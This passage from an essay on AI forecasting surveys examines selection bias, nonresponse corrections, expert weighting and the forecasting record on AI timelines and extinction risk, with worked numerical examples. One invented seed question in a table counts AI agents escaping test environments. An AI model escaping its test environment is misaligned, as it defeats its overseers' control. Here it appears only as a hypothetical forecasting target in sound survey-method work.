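Moving experts' dates later to correct for optimists entering the field would have made most forecasts on these AI questions worse. Treating the ten-year gap between AGI conference attendees and leading authors as bias, and adding ten years to the 2054 forecast, would have increased its error from about 28 years to 38. Averaging the XPT experts' probabilities with the superforecasters' would have lowered the average probability given to the four AI outcomes from 24.6% to about 17%.

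This is good evidence against applying such a correction automatically. It is weaker evidence about whether AI researchers are more optimistic than equally informed outsiders, because those outsiders might have given even later dates. These results also don't justify moving every forecast earlier, because mathematics and software are unusually easy for AI to practise, since computers can check many proofs and programs automatically. Fully automating labour also means automating work such as surgery and plumbing.

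Forecasters' record on the economy is different. Todd says that he and most others expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and they were right. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which offered cash prizes, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The same forecasters would therefore have seemed too cautious if scored only on benchmarks, and not cautious enough if scored only on the other questions.

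Scores also depend on how far ahead people were forecasting. In Michie's 1972 poll, 37 of the 63 people who gave an answer expected machines with adult human intelligence within 50 years. That deadline passed in 2022, so all 37 were too early. Forecasting gets easier closer to the event. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened a week after an AI system had reached silver-medal standard, and 21 people gave a median of December 2025. The XPT's participants had made their forecasts two years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Recent scores mostly cover one to three years, and a group could score well on them and still be wrong by decades about HLMI.

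Two recent studies recorded forecasts that should allow better tests once the outcomes are known. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected economic forecasts from AI company employees, economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. If company staff are right about discoveries but much too early about the economy, their success would more likely reflect knowledge of AI research than knowledge of AI's effects on society. If they are too early on both, selection for optimism will look more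 plausible.

### Extinction risk

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence of being right about extinction. A risk estimate for 2100 depends on when AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity, how likely people are to lose control of it, and whether they could recover. Benchmarks provide evidence mainly about timing. Even when superforecasters in the XPT assumed AGI by 2070, their median risk estimate stayed well below the AI experts'. Most of the remaining gap must have come from other judgements, which benchmark scores don't test.

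The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate XPT participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. A weak relationship could have gone undetected, because there were 38 resolved questions and participants differed little in skill, but the result gives no reason to prefer either side's estimate based on its forecasting record.

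Forecasts of dangerous abilities are more relevant than forecasts of mathematics scores. The AI Digest's followers gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Even a group unusually worried about AI underestimated how soon this would happen. But the rating measures how much a model could help someone build a weapon, so scoring forecasts of it doesn't test predictions about whether anyone will use one or whether humanity would survive.

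Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. If humanity reaches 2100, the rule Christiano applied to his bet will give superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% only 1.03 times the weight of experts who put it at 3%. If AI causes extinction, the rule will give the experts about eight times the superforecasters' weight, but nobody will be alive to use their forecasts.

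## Which corrections work, and what do they assume?

The most dependable correction is to follow up with a random sample of nonrespondents and get answers from nearly all of them. Weighting respondents by traits such as job or country works when those traits explain the link between replying and opinion, but not when people reply because of the opinion itself. Statistical models that extrapolate from respondents to everyone else need stronger assumptions, and in one survey with a known answer they made the estimate worse. Giving accurate experts more weight can improve a forecast, but it can't show what a profession believes.

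### Before the invitations go out

An organiser can prevent some selection by defining the target population precisely enough for anyone to check who belongs to it, for example as "everyone who published at NeurIPS in 2026" rather than "AI experts". If no single list covers the people of interest, the organiser can sample from several, such as lists of paper authors, laboratory staff and economists, and ask everyone identical questions in the same month. Differences between the groups then can't be due to wording or date.

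A vague invitation, like the one AI Impacts uses, keeps people from accepting or refusing because of the topic, at least until they open the survey. Paying respondents usually raises the response rate, but it can also increase the bias. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studies a survey that Statistics Norway ran in spring 2020 about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The agency invited a random sample of adults and randomly assigned each person a chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110, from zero to 10%. Government records showed the earnings of everyone invited, whether or not they replied.

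Offering the best odds of a reward raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6%. But the respondents offered those odds had earned, on average, 30% more than the population before the lockdown, compared with 18% more for respondents offered no reward. The money had mostly attracted more of the people who were already over-represented.

Varying the reward at random at least lets organisers detect such a problem without government records. The groups start out alike, so if their average answers differ, at least one group's respondents are unrepresentative. In Norway, 7.5% of respondents offered no reward had applied for unemployment benefit, compared with 10.4% of those offered the best odds of a reward.

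AI Impacts randomised who was offered a reward in a 2023 pilot, but each group had only about 1,000 addresses. Even if 150 people in each group had replied, and about 40% of them had given a particular answer, a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance. AI Impacts then offered the reward to the unpaid group too, which ended the comparison.

### Going back to a random few

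Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 researchers and 1,500 reply, of whom 40% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. The organiser then picks 300 of the 8,500 non-respondents at random, offers each of them $500 to answer three questions, and phones anyone who ignores the email. Of these, 240 answer, and 25% of them give at least 10%. Each set of answers counts in proportion to the people it represents:

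estimated share = 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25% = 27%

The 240 late answers matter far more than the first 1,500 because they represent 85% of the researchers. Chance could move the result by about 5 percentage points either way. The 60 people who refused twice add more uncertainty, since the estimate would be 23% if none of them would have given at least 10%, and 40% if all of them would have. Without the follow-up, the same worst-case assumptions would give a range of 6% to 91%.

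The follow-up would cost $120,000 in rewards. AI Impacts reports spending about $100,000 on $50 rewards, so an organiser with a similar budget could consider offering large rewards to a few hundred reluctant people rather than small ones to thousands of willing people.

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed following up with a random sample of non-respondents, but organisers rarely do this because people who have refused once tend to refuse again. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a case where it worked. A survey of about 165,000 nurses had response rates of 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 non-respondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%.

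The nurses who had first ignored the survey differed from the others in background. In California, for example, 10.6% of them were men, compared with 6% of the original respondents. But the two groups gave their hospitals the same average ratings. The follow-up made the estimate of those ratings less accurate, because it added sampling error and there was no bias to remove, but the researchers couldn't have known that without doing it.

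A follow-up with a low response rate, like Müller and Bostrom's, is of little use because most of the people it was meant to reach still didn't respond.

### Weighting, step by step

Post-stratification needs a trait that the organiser knows for the whole population and for each respondent. Suppose the organiser invites everyone in a field of 6,000 university researchers and 4,000 company researchers.

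| | University | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Replied | 1,200 (20%) | 200 (5%) | 1,400 (14%) |
| Gave a risk of at least 10% | 540 (45%) | 50 (25%) | 590 (42%) |

University researchers are 60% of the field but 86% of the replies, so each of their answers gets a weight of 60 ÷ 86, or 0.7. Company researchers are 40% of the field but 14% of the replies, so each of their answers gets a weight of 2.8. The weighted share is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 25%, or 37%, five points lower than the raw result.

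Inverse-probability weighting produces the same estimate using response rates. A university researcher had a one-in-five chance of replying, so each reply represents five people. Each company reply represents 20. The 540 worried university respondents therefore represent 2,700 people, and the 50 worried company respondents represent 1,000. Together, they again make up 37% of the field. This method is more practical when there are many traits, because a statistical model can use them all to predict each person's chance of replying.

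Both methods assume that, within each group, willingness to reply is unrelated to the answer. If worried researchers in both groups were instead three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true shares of worried researchers would be 21% at universities and 10% at companies, or 17% overall. The survey results would be the same, and weighting would still give 37%, correcting five points of a 25-point error.

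Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few people's answers get large weights. In this example, 1,400 weighted answers are about as informative as 909 unweighted ones.

### How much did weighting recover in UK Biobank?

UK Biobank, a health study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared the volunteers with people of the same ages and areas in the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. In the census, 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers.

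Van Alten and colleagues predicted participation from traits that both sources had recorded, including age, education, employment, housing and health. Including combinations of these traits, they had 4,820 possible predictors. They then weighted each volunteer by the inverse of their predicted probability of participating.

| | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
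| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |

Volunteering had also distorted the relationships between traits. Among the volunteers, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, the opposite of what the census shows. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no traits.

That figure overstates how well the method works, because the weights already included the traits being compared. When van Alten and colleagues left those traits out of the weights, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias. An AI survey is closer to this second case, because nobody has a census of opinions on extinction. Weighting also cut the effective sample size to about 32% of the original.

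Corrections would probably recover less in an AI survey. Health, education and home ownership are closely related, so a person's education helps predict their health even if nobody asks about it. The facts usually collected about AI researchers are much less useful for predicting their opinions. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, for example, conference, job, region and gender together accounted for at most 16% of the variation in forecasts.

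Whether a researcher has publicly signed a statement about AI risk may be more closely related to their opinion. An organiser could look this up for everyone on the list and include it in the weights. But the majority, who have signed nothing, could still differ among themselves in their willingness to reply.

Genetic data can reveal selection. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* reports that in UK Biobank and the customer data of the company 23andMe, genes outside the sex chromosomes seem to predict whether a participant is male or female. No known biological mechanism could cause this, and the pattern is absent from studies that enrol people more passively. The likely explanation is that some genes affect willingness to volunteer differently in men and women. Organisers of an AI survey could run a similar check by including a question whose true answer they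 already know for everyone on the sampling list, such as how many papers each person has published.

Weighting can also increase the bias. Dutz and colleagues took the Norwegian respondents who had the best odds of a reward and weighted them by age, gender, immigration status and schooling. This increased the overestimate of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 points.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model for cases where people's reasons for taking part are related to the outcome itself. It treats each person as having some willingness to reply, which depends partly on things the organiser can see, such as the reward, and partly on things nobody has recorded. If the unrecorded part is correlated with people's answers, the respondents' mean is wrong. Assuming that both follow a bell curve:

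respondents' mean = population mean + c × λ

Here c measures how strongly willingness is related to opinion. λ is the respondents' average unrecorded willingness, in standard deviations, and depends only on the response rate. It is 1.75 when 10% of people reply, 1.40 when 20% do, and zero when everyone does.

A survey with a single response rate gives one equation with two unknowns, c and the population mean. Randomly offering a reward gives a second equation. Suppose 10,000 researchers are offered no reward, 10% of them reply, and their mean risk estimate is 18%. Another 10,000 are offered a reward, 20% reply, and their mean is 16%. The mean falls by two percentage points and λ falls by about 0.355, so c is about 2 / 0.355, or 5.6. The population mean is then 16 − 5.6 × 1.40, or about 8%.

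The reward must affect whether people reply but not what they answer. Seniority wouldn't work in its place, because if senior researchers reply less often and also give lower estimates, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from who replied and how much from what senior researchers think. Sending extra reminders to randomly chosen people would work, unless the reminders annoy them enough to change their answers.

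The chosen variable must also noticeably change the response rate. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a voter survey whose organisers randomly varied an advance postcard, the survey's title, the position of political questions and the visibility of a cash payment. Together these had no detectable effect on who responded, so they were of little use for correcting nonresponse bias.

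Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, planned their survey of US professors with Heckman's method in mind. They randomised rewards and reminders, and these raised participation. However, *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) reports that of the 131,672 people who were emailed, only 4,388 completed the survey. Any correction therefore has to estimate everyone else's answers from those of the most willing 3%.

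An extrapolation that long depends heavily on the assumed shape. In the example with the two groups of 10,000, the bell curve gives a population mean of 8%. But the mean fell two points with a ten-point rise in the response rate, and continuing that trend in a straight line to a 100% response rate gives zero. Chance adds further uncertainty. With answers as varied as those in the 2023 ESPAI, the 95% range around the 8% would run from about 1% to 16%.

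The Norwegian survey can be checked against official records, which show that 57% of the population had a job before the lockdown. Among survey participants the figure was 65%. Heckman's model gave 83%, so the correction more than tripled the error.

It failed because people had stayed away for different reasons. Rewards brought in people who were more likely to have jobs, so the model assumed that the remaining non-participants were even more likely to have them. But many of them had probably never noticed the invitation, and people who answered only after a later reminder were less likely to have jobs. Dutz and colleagues built a model that treats noticing the invitation and accepting it as separate steps, and its estimates were closer to the truth. They designed it after seeing how the other methods failed on the same survey, so it needs testing on other surveys.

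AI researchers have at least as many reasons not to reply. A larger reward might have persuaded Mitchell to answer the AI Impacts survey, but it probably would not have persuaded Dietterich, who objected to the questions.

### Early and late replies

Comparing people who reply at once with people who reply after several reminders costs nothing. If late respondents are more like the people who never reply, the difference suggests which way the result is biased. In Norway, the comparison correctly indicated the direction of the bias. People who answered after the last major reminder earned less than those who answered earlier, and the population as a whole also earned less than the participants. In the voter survey, a correction based on repeated contact attempts removed the bias that the postcard and title could not have helped remove.

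The size of the bias is harder to estimate. Suppose 44% of early respondents and 36% of late ones put the risk at 10% or more. The share among people who never replied might be 30%, or 10%, or no lower than 36%. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) offers a formal way to extrapolate from such differences. Its data requirements are less demanding than those of many rival methods, but it still assumes that the pattern continues among people who never answer.

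Reminders mostly recruit people who were busy or forgot, and do little to recruit people who read the questions and objected to them. News can also change opinions between the first email and the last, so late respondents may differ from early ones only because they answered later.

### Cooke's performance weighting

The corrections above are designed to recover what a population thinks. Roger Cooke's classical model, which Bamber and colleagues used to forecast ice-sheet melting, is designed to produce a good estimate from a small panel. Each expert answers the questions of interest and some seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts usually give a median, a low value they think the true value has a 5% chance of being below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of being above.

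*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the scoring works. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the scored expert did. With ten seed questions, an expert who has one answer below the range, one above it, and four within it on each side of the median scores 0.83. An expert with three below, three above, and two within the range on each side of the median scores about 0.002.

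An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with the spread of the whole panel's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands while informativeness usually differs by a factor of a few, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

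Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), they tested whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions helped in the same studies, whose subjects ranged from ice sheets to tobacco. Scored on the same seed questions that had set the weights, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 32 studies. This test favors performance weighting, so they also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the panel on the rest. Performance weighting then won in 26 of the 33 studies.

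It won mainly because its ranges were about twice as informative, though its calibration on the held-out questions was slightly worse than that of equal weighting. This would be a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable range, but a poor one for someone mainly worried about being surprised.

Other researchers have found less benefit. Lin and Cheng compared the two methods in 40 earlier studies by leaving out one seed question at a time, and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke object that this test is biased against performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the panel's answer to it. The objection is sound, though Cooke has an interest in defending a method he invented. McAndrew and Reich's COVID-19 panel also gained little from weighting by past performance.

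### Seed questions for AI

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, in the same format as the questions of interest. The best ones are about the same subject and have answers that become available soon after the survey. Questions about a neighbouring subject, with answers that already exist, are a last resort. The examples below are invented.

| Seed question | For timelines | For extinction-level risk |
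|---|---|---|
| Same subject, answer still to come | Longest software task AI completes by the end of the year | Number of AI agents reported to have escaped a test environment next year |
| Same subject, answer exists but is unpublished | An unreleased model's score on a benchmark | Share of safety tests an unreleased model failed |
| Neighbouring subject, answer still to come | Industrial robots sold next year | Days until most companies fix the next major software flaw |
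| Neighbouring subject, answer already exists | Years from the first electric motors to their use in most factories | Recorded escapes of dangerous germs from laboratories since 2000 |

The date of HLMI is a quantity, so it fits Cooke's format. But the calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent, and 15 questions about benchmarks would all depend on how fast AI improves. One unexpected advance could put every answer above every expert's range and make the whole panel look poorly calibrated. Mixing benchmarks with robot sales, electricity use and employment would reduce this problem. But even a mixed set would test forecasts over only a year or two, and skill at those may not carry over to events decades away.

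Extinction is a yes-or-no event, and Cooke's model is mainly for quantities. According to Hanea and Nane, a version for yes-or-no events needs many more seed questions, and organisers shouldn't mix the two formats. Very small probabilities make the method even harder to use. In the XPT, AI experts gave extinction from AI a 3% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. If the two groups gave those same probabilities to each of a set of rare, independent events, it would take about 80 events, on average, to favour the experts by 20 to 1 if they were right, and about 160 to favour the superforecasters by as much if they were right, but nobody has a list of 160 events that resemble human extinction.

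Seed questions could still test parts of the argument, such as how often safety measures fail or how fast governments respond. An expert who is consistently wrong about those would deserve less trust on the larger question, but a good record wouldn't show that the expert can judge whether a failure would kill everyone.

### Pooling or reporting groups separately

If a survey organiser combines several groups' answers into one headline number, the largest group can largely determine the result. Suppose 2,700 paper authors, 200 laboratory employees and 100 safety researchers answer the same question, and 38%, 60% and 90% of them put the risk at 10% or more. The pooled share is 41%, close to the paper authors' 38%, because they gave nine-tenths of the answers. If the laboratory employees' share had been 20% instead of 60%, the pooled share would still have been 39%.

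Giving each group equal weight produces 63% instead. But if the organiser had split the authors into university and company researchers, and both had answered 38%, the average of the four groups would be 57%. Equal weighting therefore depends on how the organiser divides the groups, while pooling gives the longest list the most influence. Pooling makes sense when the groups make up a defined population of known size, because the organiser can then use post-stratification. Otherwise, reporting the three results separately is more informative than averaging them.

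One reasonable argument for reporting a single number is that journalists will pick one anyway. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the 2023 ESPAI's HLMI forecast had been reported much more widely than its FAOL forecast. Adamczewski combined the two questions, used medians instead of means, and got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. Combining them makes selective quotation harder, but it also hides the decades-long gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions.

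Adamczewski's other recommendation, to show how much respondents disagree, is easier to accept. In the combined results, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On FAOL alone, many answers for the years 2080 and 2100 were close to 0% or 100%, so an average near the middle would describe an opinion few people held.

### What to disclose, and a table for readers

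Readers can't judge a survey from its headline and sample size. A useful report would include:

- the target population, the source of the names and the people it leaves out;
- how many people in each group the organisers invited, and how many opened, started and finished the survey;
- the invitation, the rewards, the number of reminders, and any organisers or funders that invitees could see;
- the exact questions, their order, and how many people answered each version;
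- results for each group, before and after weighting, with the spread of answers;
- separate results for early and late respondents, and for people offered different rewards;
- what the organisers know about non-respondents, including the results of any follow-up.

Publishing anonymous individual answers is better still, since it lets other people try different methods, as Adamczewski did.

Even when a report leaves out most of this, readers can check how much selection it would take to overturn the main claim. The table gives the share of everyone invited who hold the reported opinion, under different assumptions about how likely they are to reply compared with everyone else. It doesn't correct for people missing from the invitation list or for the wording of the question.

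| Published share | Half as readily | 1.5 times | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| 30% | 46% | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| 40% | 57% | 31% | 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 60% | 75% | 50% | 43% | 33% |
| 70% | 82% | 61% | 54% | 44% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% | 67% | 57% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 82% | 75% |

For scale, response rates differed by a factor of up to about 1.5 between groups in the 2023 ESPAI, and by a factor of about 2.4 between LEAP invitees with and without ties to effective altruism. The "half as readily" column is also worth checking, because people who hold an opinion may be less likely to respond.

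In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. If these sceptics were twice as likely to reply as other members, their true share of the membership would be 61%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be 86%. They would be a minority of members only if they were more than three times as likely to reply as everyone else.
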